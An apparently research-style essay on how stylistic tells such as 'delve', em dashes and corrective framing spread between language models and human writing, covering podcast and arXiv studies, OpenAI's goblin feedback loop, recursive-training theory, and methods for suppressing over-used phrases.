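The researchers applied the same procedure to words that ChatGPT should not have affected, to see how often such a gap arises by chance. The early rise of "delve" in science and technology podcasts stood out clearly (p = 0.01), while its rises in business (p = 0.04) and education (p = 0.06) were close to the usual significance threshold. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts relative to their controls, 13 of them by a clear margin. "Boast", "meticulous"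 and "showcase" have stayed above their controls, but "underscore" declined.

This is the best evidence that people adopt model wording, though it may still include some chatbot-written text read aloud. Both filters for spontaneous speech are applied to the middle of an episode, but a host may read a prepared introduction at the start. If a chatbot wrote a line such as "Today we delve into the history of tea", its words would be counted as spontaneous speech. Counting only words from the middle of each episode would test whether such introductions affect the result.

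Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%, and only 15 people had noticed anything unusual about its vocabulary. Since the researchers chose at random which synonym the chatbot used with each person, the chatbot must have caused the difference. The experiment covered only one session, so it can't show whether the effect lasts for weeks.

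### When people avoid a tell

As in podcasts, "delve" later became less common in paper abstracts. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in the abstracts of about 1.3 million papers submitted to arXiv between 2018 and 2024. They date the decline of "delve", "intricate" and several other words to April 2024, soon after researchers publicly named them as signs of ChatGPT. Use of "additionally", which is also common in ChatGPT's output but attracts less suspicion, kept rising.

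The release of GPT-4o in May 2024 could also explain the fall in "delve", because newer models use the word less. Geng and Trotta reply that the fall began too early for a new model to have caused it. This is a good argument for the first weeks, but it doesn't show whether avoidance or newer models caused the decline in the months that followed. Authors may also tell a chatbot which words to avoid. When Geng and Trotta asked GPT-4o mini to leave out four words while revising abstracts, the words became rarer but did not disappear.

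Evidence from speech more strongly supports the idea that people are avoiding "delve". In all four samples with later figures, its use fell below its old level. If speakers had just stopped hearing it from chatbots, its use would probably have returned to that level. Speakers might instead have been copying newer GPT models, which use the word less than people do. But Yakura and colleagues found no general decline in the words that ChatGPT disfavours, so avoidance is the better explanation.

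Later data from scientific writing also show a notorious word declining while less famous ones keep rising. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) counted words in abstracts from the journals of MDPI, a large open-access publisher. "Delve" rose from almost nothing in 2022 to 0.3% of abstracts in 2024, then fell to 0.1% in 2025. From 2024 to 2025, "underscore" rose from 1.6% to 2.5% and "enhance" from 8.9% to 11.6%. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) finds that style words in computer science abstracts rise and then fall far more often in the ChatGPT era than in earlier periods, and suggests that attempts to avoid detection may be one cause.

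So the phrases most likely to reach a later training corpus may be the ones that few people have noticed. Searching the web only for well-known tells would underestimate how much model phrasing the web contains.

Trying to avoid sounding like a model can also change a text in ways that writers don't intend. In Mezeklieva's 2026 experiment, GPT-5.2 wrote 21 short news articles, and a chain of five people edited each one to make it sound more human. Each person received the previous person's version and heard that a model had already learned from the earlier edits. A chain would have stopped if two people in a row thought they had failed to improve the text, but all 21 reached the end. Five people reported failure, four of them in the last two rounds, which may mean that the task was getting harder.

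The vocabulary of the articles narrowed with each editor. Mezeklieva measured it with a score that is higher when a text goes longer without repeating words. The score fell by about ten points per editor, from starting values mostly between 115 and 290. The articles also became less varied as a group from round to round, so the editors weren't offsetting the loss by choosing different words from one another. Sentence structure showed no systematic change.

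The participants judged their own success, so the experiment doesn't show that other readers would have found the articles more human. It also had no comparison group that edited the same articles for some other purpose, such as making them clearer. Some of the narrowing may occur whenever five people in turn simplify a short news article.

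## Testing whether recycled output strengthens a phrase in later models

Claim 5 needs separate tests for the internal and public loops because recycled text enters training differently in each. A company's own model answers may make up much of a small fine-tuning dataset, whereas model text on the web mixes with human writing before a later model learns from it. OpenAI has documented a likely case of the internal loop. The public loop has been studied through theory and small experiments but has not yet been tested directly.

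### OpenAI's goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT sounded overfamiliar, and the company checked ChatGPT's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include both words in the check. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared in metaphors, as in the invented example "There's a little goblin in your spreadsheet formula." OpenAI doesn't give the rate before the launch, so readers can't calculate an over-use ratio from these figures.

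The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and the company looked at which answers contained them. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and one called "Nerdy" came with an instruction to be playful and to "undercut pretension". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word occurred about 78 times as often per response with this personality as without it.

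The instruction could explain part of that gap, since a model will use more whimsical words when asked to be playful. To see whether training had also contributed, OpenAI compared the model's answers to the same tasks during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward for the Nerdy personality scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers without them.

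Developers had applied this reward only to answers written under the Nerdy instruction. But when OpenAI tracked the two words during training, their use rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the instruction as in answers written with it. The company then searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

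OpenAI concludes that a feedback loop was at work. The reward made creature words more common, some of the answers containing them became fine-tuning examples, and those examples strengthened the habit. The evidence is better for some steps than for others:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The reward favoured creature words | Measured, in 76.2% of datasets |
| The words spread to answers without the Nerdy instruction | Parallel rise measured, cause inferred |
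| Model answers with the words entered the fine-tuning data | Words found in the data, no number given |
| Fine-tuning on those answers strengthened the habit | Inferred |

The parallel rise could have happened without any recycling, because the same weights produce every answer and a change that the reward causes under one instruction can carry over to others within a single training run. Isolating the effect of recycled answers would require training the model twice with the same rewards, once with the creature examples and once without them, and OpenAI reports no such test.

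GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never launched it with the Nerdy personality. Recycled output could explain the increase, but GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may have affected it directly. The drop in mentions in March 2026 isn't evidence either way, because OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality that month. Nerdy answers had contained two-thirds of the goblins, so removing them would cut the total by about two-thirds even if the model stayed the same.

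The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* states as fact that a feedback loop spread the habit, which is more than the measurements show. It also quotes a stopgap instruction that OpenAI added to its coding tool, Codex, not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. Counts from Codex after that change would reflect the instruction as well as what the model had learned.

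OpenAI's investigation explains fairly well how the word "goblin" spread, but it gives a poor account of where the word came from. In an online discussion of the case, one commenter objected that OpenAI had not explained why mentions of goblins increased under the Nerdy personality. The commenter suspected a popular AI blog that had called GPT-5 a "research goblin", but withdrew the idea on learning that people had noticed goblins in April 2025, months before that post. The objection still holds, because a reward for playfulness could favour many kinds of joke, and OpenAI doesn't say what in the scoring favoured creatures.

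### Retraining models on their own answers

A controlled experiment can test the step that OpenAI had to infer. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained models on their predecessors' output. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. They gave the models one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism, cynicism about human nature, or a mystical, effusive tone that they call "bliss".

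The procedure for supervised fine-tuning was as follows:

1. Fine-tune a model on a small set of examples that show the trait.
2. Have this model answer a set of questions, such as requests for advice about work or health.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on those answers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with each new model.

GPT-4o mini scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth round or later, its score rose at least 15 points above the first trained model's score.

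In most runs the trait stayed level or faded. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, bliss held steady, and with enough starting examples it lasted at least 20 rounds without growing. Optimism grew with 24 starting examples and 30 or 40 answers per round, but it faded when two more starting examples were added. The researchers reran one of the growing cases ten times from the same starting model with new random choices, and none reproduced the growth. In one case the model ended up writing little except lucky emojis.

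Roe and colleagues also trained base models on free-standing documents, which is closer to training on text from the public web. The trait grew in 12 of 270 runs. They cite an earlier experiment in which GPT-2's political bias did increase as researchers retrained it on political texts it had written. But recycling output alone seems an unreliable way to strengthen a habit.

Preference training amplified traits under a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme, whereas training a model only to imitate its predecessor rarely did. Each round of preference training started from the previous round's model and favoured that model's answers over the original model's, which kept pushing the model further from its starting point. When each round started from the original model instead, the growth mostly disappeared.

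This supports the part of OpenAI's explanation about the reward more than the idea that fine-tuning on the model's own answers added to the habit. However, Roe and colleagues trained on sampled answers without using a reward to select them, while OpenAI may have used one. Suppose a model mentions goblins in 1% of its answers, but in 2% of its high-scoring ones. If developers fine-tune the next model only on the high-scoring answers, and it matches that rate, it will mention goblins twice as often as its predecessor.

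The experiment used only 12 questions per trait and measured personas and beliefs, so a word or sentence pattern might behave differently. One of the amplified bliss answers does contain a tell, the corrective framing in "You aren't the storm. You're the shore." But this may be part of the persona, because another bliss sample has the same structure. Counting the pattern in the answers from each round would show whether it became more common.

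### Model collapse, drift and selection

Earlier researchers mostly studied whether training on recycled text would make models worse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) are usually cited for model collapse, the loss of quality and variety when models train on their own output over successive generations. Guo and colleagues (2024) studied this decline in language models. According to Roe and colleagues, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) later showed that keeping real data in the training mixture can prevent collapse.

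Collapse and the growth of a tell are different outcomes. In a collapse, rare words and constructions disappear, and what remains is more uniform.

*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) helps to separate the two mathematically. It uses n-gram models, which choose each word based on the previous few. In the simplest version, the model ignores context and draws each word with a probability equal to its share of the corpus. In each generation, M newly drawn words replace part of the corpus, and the next model learns from the result.

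If a word has frequency p, its expected frequency in the next generation is also p. Recycling by itself therefore favours no word. But the actual count varies by chance, and the probability that the batch doesn't contain the word at all is

(1 − p)^M.

A word that occurs once per million words has a 37% chance of being missing from a batch of one million words, and a less than 0.01% chance of being missing from a batch of ten million. If a batch without the word replaces the entire corpus, no later model can produce the word. Riis calls these chance changes drift, by analogy with the way rare genes disappear from small populations.

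Random drift is too weak to explain tells in collections as large as the web. A word that occurs ten times per million words should appear about 10,000 times in a billion words, and chance would typically change that count by about 100, or 1%. The change is as likely to be a decrease as an increase.

Longer phrases are more likely to disappear because each exact sequence is rarer. When a sequence disappears, an n-gram model falls back on shorter ones, and its prose becomes more generic. Riis shows this with a model of three-word sequences trained on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction. Over ten generations of 120,000 tokens each, rare sequences vanished and common ones became more frequent. This could make a stock phrase more common and more distinctive wording rarer, but the effect would be much weaker in a web crawl, which is far larger than the Conan Doyle experiment.

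Selection, the other force in the theory, can change a phrase's expected rate. Editors, search engines and data filters influence which texts later models learn from. Suppose a text with a certain phrase is 20% more likely to be kept than one without it, and models otherwise copy their data exactly. If model text replaces the whole corpus each generation, a rare phrase will be about six times as common after ten generations (1.2 to the power of 10). An editor who deletes "delve" selects against the word.

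The overall result depends on which text is selected for publication. In Riis's model, a population that publishes what it generates without selection ends up with text that a short-memory model could have written. Selecting for quality, correctness or novelty can preserve richer structure. The theory doesn't predict which phrases will persist, since that depends on what real editors and filters tend to keep.

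Language models already help select training text. *FineWeb*, Hugging Face's account of an open training corpus, describes a filter that works this way. The team had Llama 3 70B Instruct score 500,000 web samples for educational value, then trained a smaller program to imitate the scores. That program removed 92% of the corpus, leaving 1.3 trillion tokens. A model's scores can therefore shape later training data even if people wrote every page. Comparing how often tells appear before and after filtering would show whether the filter favours text that contains them.

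Riis also proves that a model trained to predict the next word will learn the rates in the published text as closely as its design permits. If large language models behave similarly, any lasting growth in a phrase's use must come from selection or post-training. Riis doesn't claim that modern language models follow n-gram rules exactly, and doesn't test the theory on them.

### A toy model of the public loop

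The earlier formula for claim 5 can be followed over many generations. The following calculation is an illustration with invented values. With h for the human rate, r for the previous model's rate, s for the share of model text and a for the multiplying effect of post-training and sampling, the next model's rate is

a × [(1 − s)h + s r].

If a and s stay the same in every generation, the rate stops changing when the next model's rate equals r. Setting the two equal and solving for r gives

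r = h × a(1 − s) ÷ (1 − as).

This works only while a × s is less than 1. One extra use of the phrase per million words of model text adds s uses per million to the training data. Post-training multiplies that by a, so the next model's output has a × s extra uses per million words. If a × s is 0.5, each round adds half as much as the one before and the rate levels off, but if it is more than 1, each round adds more than the last.

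The table gives the over-use ratio for a phrase that post-training makes five times as common:

| Generation | 10% model text | 35% model text |
|---|---|---|
| First model, trained only on human text | 5 | 5 |
| Second | 7 | 12 |
| Third | 8 | 24 |
| Fourth | 8.5 | 46 |
| Long run | 9 | Grows until something stops it |

If a is 5, the threshold is a model-text share of 20%. Visokay and colleagues estimated a share of 24% for web pages in August 2026, which is above that threshold, and they write that earlier models increasingly shape the style of newer ones. But they measured web pages, not the models trained on them, and 24% is probably too high a value for s. It is a share of pages rather than tokens, and it includes pages that people wrote and a model only edited. Developers also mix recent crawls with older ones, books and code.

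Different models also have different tells. Suppose machine text makes up 24% of the data, and a third of it comes from the only model family that overuses a phrase, while the rest uses the phrase at the human rate. The effective value of s for that phrase is then 8%, and the ratio settles at about 7.7 instead of growing without limit.

The assumption that a stays constant is harder to defend. In Juzek and Ward's comparison, post-training made the verb "underscore" 29 times as common in Llama's output. If every generation multiplied the word's rate by 29, a model-text share of 3.5% would cause runaway growth. Yet "underscore" has faded from most recent models. Developers may have changed their training data or rewards, or acted against well-known tells, any of which would have changed a.

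Growth would also have a limit. In the reward formula, training multiplies the odds that an answer contains the phrase, so the share of such answers can't exceed 100%. Suppose the phrase appears in 1% of human texts, training multiplies the odds by five, and model text makes up 35% of the data. The share starts at about 5% in the first model and eventually levels off at 56%. Users would probably complain well before then, as they did about ChatGPT's tone.

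### When a tell grows on the web and disappears from models

The em dash suggests that the public loop doesn't always keep strengthening a tell. Its rate in new web pages nearly doubled in three years, yet GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 have largely dropped it. The rate on the web evidently doesn't determine the rate in a finished model.

In the toy model, this means that *a* is well below 1. If *a* is 0.1 and model text makes up 35% of the data, a phrase settles at about 7% of its human rate. Each new model's output then makes the phrase rarer in the text that later models learn from.

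This rules out the idea that a phrase must keep becoming more common once models have spread it. A base model may still have learned to use more dashes from recycled text, and post-training may then have removed them along with many others. The dash's rise on the web is also recent, so a training corpus may contain few of the pages that reflect it. If pages with twice the old rate make up a tenth of the corpus, the overall rate rises by only 10%. Nobody could detect such a small increase in a finished model whose post-training had cut dashes by almost 90%.

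Base models do seem to learn from chatbot text, as the results for Llama 3.1 suggested. Another sign is the way they refuse harmful requests. Llama 1, whose web data predates ChatGPT, often refuses bluntly in a few words. The base versions of Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, both trained after ChatGPT's release, often sound like chatbots when they refuse.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of chatbot text on the public web, because developers may also have added such text deliberately, as Qwen's developers did for the next version of their model. Llama 1 was also a generally weaker model, so its blunt refusals may have had another cause.

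### FineWeb's test across web crawls

The FineWeb team came close to a direct test, though it didn't set out to study style. The researchers had noticed that some Common Crawl snapshots produced better models than others, so they trained two models with 1.8 billion weights on each of 96 snapshots. Each model learned from a different random sample of 27 billion tokens from its snapshot, after the same basic filtering. The 192 models took more than 60,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s.

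Hugging Face reports that models trained on several recent web crawls performed well. The team wondered whether machine-written text was responsible, so it counted how often the crawls contained seven phrases common in ChatGPT's output: "delve", "rich tapestry", "intertwined", "dive into", "it's important to note", "certainly!" and "as a large language model". Their frequency stayed roughly constant until a crawl from spring 2023, then rose steeply.

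This is further evidence for claim 4, particularly because the researchers counted the phrases after their pipeline's basic filtering, not just on individual websites. They scored their models on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and concluded that the additional machine text did not seem to do drastic harm in training runs of this size. They report no count of "delve" or the other phrases in the models' output, so the results don't address claim 5.

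### The missing experiment

To test the public loop, a researcher could train the same model on crawls from before and after late 2022 and count tells before any post-training. The main steps would be:

1. Choose several crawls from each period, apply the same filters, and take samples of equal size.
2. Train identical models from scratch on the samples, with at least two runs per crawl.
3. Have every model continue the same human-written passages from before ChatGPT.
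4. Count known tells in the continuations, along with ordinary words that chatbots don't overuse.
5. Compare each phrase's rate in the output with its rate in that model's own training sample.

If models trained on later crawls use "delve" more often, that would suggest that recycled text had strengthened the word. Step 5 would then compare the increase in their output with the increase in their training data. If the word is 50% more common in both, the models have reproduced the change. If it is 50% more common in the data but twice as common in the output, pre-training has amplified it.

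Crawls differ in more than their share of machine text. Subjects change from year to year, and the FineWeb team couldn't explain why some crawls produced much worse models. Using several crawls per period and a list of control words would help separate tells from general changes in vocabulary. The researcher could also use a detector to remove machine-written pages from a recent crawl, replace them with other pages from the same crawl, and train another model on the result. But detectors make mistakes, and removing human pages that resemble chatbot prose would lower the rate of tells even if recycled output had no effect.

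A cleaner design would start with a corpus from before 2022 and replace a known share of its pages with machine-written pages on the same topics. Comparing models trained with shares of 0%, 10% and 35% would test the toy model's assumption that the effect grows in proportion to s. This design would give firm control over the cause, but the inserted pages would lack the variety of models, prompts and human editing found on the real web, so the two designs would complement each other.

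Detecting a small change in how often models use a rare word requires a lot of output. Suppose the true rates are five and six uses per million words. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance threshold, a researcher would need about 86 million words from each group, and more if the uses cluster in a few texts. It would be more efficient to record the probability that each model gives to "delve" at every position in a fixed set of human texts. Averaging those probabilities would reveal small differences without requiring the models to generate the word.

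The experiment would then need a second stage, in which both base models go through the same post-training. Suppose that before post-training, one model uses a phrase twice per million words and the other uses it three times. If the rates afterwards are 10 and 15, post-training multiplies the earlier rate, as the toy model assumes. If both models end up at 10, post-training sets the rate regardless of the earlier one, and the public loop has no effect on what users read.

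Some of the models needed for this test may already exist. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), the paper on the same corpus, states that the team released all the models from its experiments on the dataset. If these include the 192 models trained on single crawls, the first two steps are largely complete. Because the work dates from 2024, a test using these models could cover "delve" and other early tells but not the later rise of the em dash.

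Another possible source is *PIT-1B*, a family of small base models trained on monthly FineWeb snapshots in chronological order, so that each version reflects the text available up to a particular month. But if each version continues from the one before, later versions have also had more training. A rise in "delve" could then come from either the new text or the extra training, so a researcher would have to compare the rise with the trend before ChatGPT.

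For a different kind of comparison, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a large model pre-trained on 30 trillion tokens, with no model-written data added deliberately. The company also tried to remove machine-written text from the material it collected, which includes web pages up to September 2025. It used language models to clean some pages, but they could only keep or delete existing text, not add their own phrases. It did not train the model on the outputs of other companies' models.

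If a count of tells in this model's base and finished versions found the usual ones only in the finished version, it would show that post-training can produce them without a large supply of recycled text. A lack of tells would be harder to interpret, because it could result from either Microsoft's filtering of the web or its choices about rewards and example answers. To measure the filtering's effect, Microsoft would have to train a second model on the same sources with the machine-written pages left in.

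## Reducing tells, and what that shows about their cause

The easiest way to reduce a tell is to ask the model to avoid it, and the hardest is to change the model's training. Either way, someone first has to decide how much of the pattern should remain, because human writers use it too.

### A target for corrective framing

The most detailed attempt to set such a target is Federico Boggia's *Artificial Epanorthosis*. It follows the French rhetorician Pierre Fontanier in defining epanorthosis as returning to what one has said to strengthen, soften or retract it. Software can't recognise every such correction, so Boggia counted three wordings: "not X, but Y", "not only X but Y" and the two-sentence form "Not X. Y."

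Three sizes of Anthropic's Claude wrote the model texts from prompts that didn't mention rhetoric. The human texts included Wikipedia and Wikinews articles, scientific abstracts, Stack Exchange answers, Conan Doyle's fiction, John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* and speeches by Lincoln and Jefferson. The table gives uses per 10,000 words. Boggia calls the ratio in the last column the Epanorthosis Index.

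| Genre | People | Claude | Claude ÷ people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Scientific abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Informal answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 |
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 |
| Promotional text | – | 26.4 | – |

Only the over-use in speeches (p = 0.03) and the under-use in informal answers (p = 0.05) are statistically significant, and neither would be after correcting for testing seven genres. The human speeches are also at least a century old, so part of the gap in speeches may reflect a change in taste.

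Counting errors could change the ratios of model to human rates considerably. When two people checked an Italian version of the program by hand, 82% of its hits in model text were genuine corrections, compared with 17% in human text, where most hits were ordinary contrasts. If the English program makes the same errors, the true rates in speeches are about 27 for Claude and 2.5 for people, a ratio of 11. The ratio for informal answers rises from 0.2 to about 0.8. This adjustment is rough, because the check covered only 26 passages of model text and nobody has checked the English program this way.

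Wikinews reports used these wordings about a seventh as often as Mill did. If corrective framing came from journalism, it probably came from columns and features, which the sample doesn't cover.

Counting uses of "not X but Y" doesn't show whether each correction was needed. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied the Mandarin equivalent in *Not X, but When*, and found that five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as people in their answers. They had Claude judge, for 307 of these uses, whether the context gave a reason to deny X and whether the denial told the reader anything. "The fault is not in the battery but in the cable" helps someone who has just replaced the battery, but it is pointless if nobody suspected the battery.

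Of the models' corrections, 45.9% were useful, 52.8% were correct but unneeded, and 1.3% were wrong. Of 33 human corrections, 63.6% were useful. Multiplying these shares by the overall rates suggests that models make useful corrections 1.8 to 6.6 times as often as people do, though the comparison is loose because the human texts answered different prompts. Deleting every unneeded correction might therefore still leave the models above the human rate. Deleting every correction would also remove the nearly half that help the reader. It would be better to aim for the human rate for the genre and keep the useful corrections.

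### Instructions in the prompt

Boggia had the three Claude models write 72 Italian texts. For half of them, the prompt included an extra line telling the model to write affirmatively and avoid several forms of corrective framing. The instruction cut the rate of corrective framing per 10,000 words from 39.6 to 10.9 in speeches and from 56.9 to 17.2 in argumentative essays. In promotional text the rate fell from 32.3 to 16.8, which could be due to chance.

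No single model came close to the rates in human Italian texts, which used the figure about 14 times per 10,000 words in speeches and 12 in argument, although the averages across the three models seemed to match them well. The two larger models stopped using the figure altogether, while the smallest only about halved its rate. If all three wrote equal amounts, the smallest must still have used it about 33 times per 10,000 words in speeches.

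An instruction can also remove some tells and leave others. *The Last Fingerprint* reports that when 12 models were told to write flowing prose without Markdown, headings and bullet points almost disappeared, but GPT-4.1's em dashes fell only from 10.62 to 9.10 per 1,000 words. Some models kept using dashes even after an explicit ban. The paper explains the dash as a remnant of Markdown that survives because it is also normal punctuation. The results fit that explanation, but dashes unrelated to Markdown would also survive an instruction to avoid it.

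Forbidding a word by name can make a model more likely to use it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines cases where a model used a word that its prompt had forbidden. In just over a quarter of them, naming the word had raised its probability. The paper suggests forbidding a category, such as cities, instead of naming "Paris".

Yu, Mathew and Wang (2026), in *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing*, had more success by having the model test its own text. Their system drafts responses to public tenders, and its answers often began by restating the requirement. They told the model to delete everything in its first sentence that came from the requirement and to start again if nothing specific was left. One common kind of restatement fell from 35 of 144 openings to 2 of 44, and another fell from 37 of 144 to none.

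Yu and colleagues then described two of the remaining kinds of fault in the prompt, with examples, and 25 of the 26 faults left after that were of those kinds. They conclude that naming a construction concentrates it. But they named these kinds because they were still occurring, so most of the remaining faults might have belonged to them anyway. One adjective rose from 11 to 18 to 29 uses over successive attempts to forbid it. This is better evidence that forbidding a wording can backfire, although other parts of the system may have changed between runs. Boggia's instruction also named the wordings it forbade and still worked, at least on the larger models.

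If a model stops using a pattern when told to, it can write without the pattern and uses it only by default. Instructions don't change the model's weights, so this result doesn't show which training stage set that default.

### Selecting and rewriting finished text

Another option is to generate several drafts and keep the one with the fewest corrections. With six drafts per prompt, Boggia cut the average Italian rate from 59.9 to 20.9 per 10,000 words, but this required six times as much generation. Asking the model to rewrite its draft in affirmative form cut the rate to zero with one more call. Both methods favor fewer corrections, so they can push the rate below that of human writing. Choosing the draft closest to the human rate would be a simple improvement, but it would require longer texts, since a short one may contain only one or two corrections.

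The drafts came from an unmodified model, so it could already produce plainer wording. The tells are just more probable in its output, and that tendency could have come from any part of training.

### Blocking phrases during generation

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, built a list of each model's over-used phrases and compared several ways to remove them. They made the list as follows:

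1. Have the model write 2,000 pieces of fiction from prompts posted on Reddit.
2. Divide each word's frequency by its frequency in general English.
3. Do the same for two- and three-word phrases, using stories from Reddit and older books from Project Gutenberg as the human baseline.
4. Ban the items with the highest ratios. A typical list of 2,000 has 1,000 words and 500 phrases of each length.

Google's Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as people do, and the sequence "heart hammered ribs" (with common words removed) 1,192 times as often. The single-word ratios are inflated because the model wrote only fiction, while the baseline covers all kinds of English. "Shimmered", for example, has a ratio of 2,882, but human novelists would also use it far more than people do in general.

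The crudest way to block a phrase is to ban its first token. If the software splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning the word also blocks every other word that starts with the token "cat". With 8,000 items banned this way, the writing score fell from 68 to 28 out of 100.

Paech and colleagues' program waits until a whole banned phrase has appeared, then returns to its first token, multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10s) and samples again. The setting s runs from 0 (no ban) to 1 (a full ban). If a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, "Tapestry" might have a probability of 99% and the next candidate, "Mural", 0.05%. At s = 0.2, "Tapestry" drops to about 1%, which is still 20 times the probability of "Mural", so the model can still use the word where the subject requires it.

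At full strength, the program removed every listed phrase without lowering the writing score. It can also search for sentence patterns, and it removed the targeted forms of corrective framing from a small Qwen model's output. But it reduced generation speed by 69% with 1,000 banned items and by 96% with 8,000, so a text took about 3 and 25 times as long, respectively.

### Further training against a list

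To avoid that delay, Paech and colleagues trained the model to make the same choices by itself. Each time the program goes back, it records the story so far, the token that began the banned phrase ("Elara") and several acceptable alternatives ("Nadia", "Freya"). Their training method, final token preference optimization (FTPO), makes the alternatives more likely than the banned token. It stops raising an alternative's probability once that alternative is about seven times as likely as the banned token, and it penalises changes to the scores of all other tokens. When the researchers disabled the stopping rule, the model repeated single words.

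They compared FTPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which has no such rule, on Gemma 3 12B. GPT-5 gave the writing scores.

| Method and list size | Banned phrases removed | Writing score | Vocabulary variety (original = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

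FTPO removed more of the listed phrases and did less damage, but the score on a test of general knowledge still fell from 59.0% to 55.9% with the 2,000-item list. On Llama 3.3 70B, which was more easily damaged, a restricted version of FTPO removed only 66% of banned phrases.

Boggia tried to train away corrective framing with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be attached to a model and scaled up or down. A first attempt used DPO on 570 pairs of emphatic and plain answers, and the rate rose from 60.3 to 68.9 per 10,000 words. Supervised fine-tuning on the plain answers from 797 pairs worked far better, cutting the rate in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B from 75.4 to 1.7. Boggia then varied the adapter's strength:

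| Adapter strength | Speeches | Promotional text | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (off) | 64.5 | 68.5 | 51.3 |
| 0.25 | 33.3 | 96.0 | 38.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 32.7 | 37.5 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 7.7 | 12.3 |
| 1 (full) | 0 | 14.1 | 0 |

A strength of 0.75 brings the figure's rate in argument almost exactly to the human rate of 12, but removes the figure from speeches, where people use it about 14 times. No single setting suits both genres. Each rate comes from only 12 texts, so the jump in promotional text at 0.25 may be noise. Boggia didn't measure whether the adapter changed the content of the answers.

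The failed DPO run doesn't rule out preference training as a cause of the habit. The run used little data and has no significance test, and DPO did remove about 80% of the banned phrases from the output of Paech and colleagues' models.

Late training can suppress a habit whatever its origin, as *The Last Fingerprint* suggests it did with the few em dashes in Llama's base model. So removing a habit by fine-tuning on 797 examples doesn't show that the habit is superficial or that it came from late training.

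### When another phrase takes its place

When a phrase is removed, other wording has to take its place. Suppose a model names its heroine Elara in 60% of stories, Lyra in 20% and something else in the remaining 20%. If a ban on Elara leaves the other names in the same proportions, Lyra rises to 50% and becomes the next tell.

The idea behind a banned word can also persist. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), a concept's name disappeared from the output when the prompt included an instruction not to mention it. The texts were still slightly closer in meaning to the concept, by 0.23 standard deviations, than texts whose prompts had never mentioned it.

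Yu and colleagues saw substitution in their tender responses. In the run where they counted the fewest openings of two unwanted kinds, an AI judge passed only 14 of 40 answers, because the model was now restating requirements in forms they hadn't counted. Claude Opus 5.5 may be another example. It avoids "it's not X, it's Y", but Graphite found it uses "rather than simply" at 32 times the human rate and "not only about" at 13 times.

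Counting only the banned phrases misses all this, so the check has to cover the whole vocabulary. Suppose people use "delve" and "unpack" twice per million words each, while a model uses "delve" 40 times and "unpack" twice. The total difference from human use is 38. If a ban cuts "delve" to zero and "unpack" rises to 40, the total rises to 40 even though the banned word is gone. Graphite's divergence score makes a similar comparison across all words. By that measure, GPT-6 Astra is further from human writing than the much older GPT-4.1, although Astra uses well-known tells less often than people do.

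The score covers only single words, so the same comparison should be made for phrases and for the part-of-speech templates that Shaib and colleagues used. It should also use new prompts, because a model may have learned to avoid the phrase only in the kind of text used for training.

Paech and colleagues' software can rebuild its list after the first ban to catch new tells, but their published settings for the 2,000-item list add nothing in the second round, so their removal rates cover only the original list. Encouragingly, they also report that the words and phrases their retrained Gemma over-used were closer to those over-used by human authors than any other tested model's were.

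### Changing the reward or the data

A developer can also try to stop the habit from forming. OpenAI had identified the reward that favoured goblins, so it could remove that reward, but a general reward for good answers may favour a phrase without anyone intending it.

Peng and colleagues tested for such a preference by taking answers containing the Mandarin construction, reversing it to "Y, not X", and having five public reward models score both versions. Where the correction was unneeded, three models scored the original higher in 68% to 77% of comparisons, excluding ties. A fourth showed a weaker preference for the original, and the fifth preferred the reversed order. Two chatbots acting as judges also favoured the original over a version that kept only Y, though GPT did so only slightly. Their preference was no stronger when the correction was needed. These results are a reason for caution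 about any remedy that a model has graded, including FTPO.

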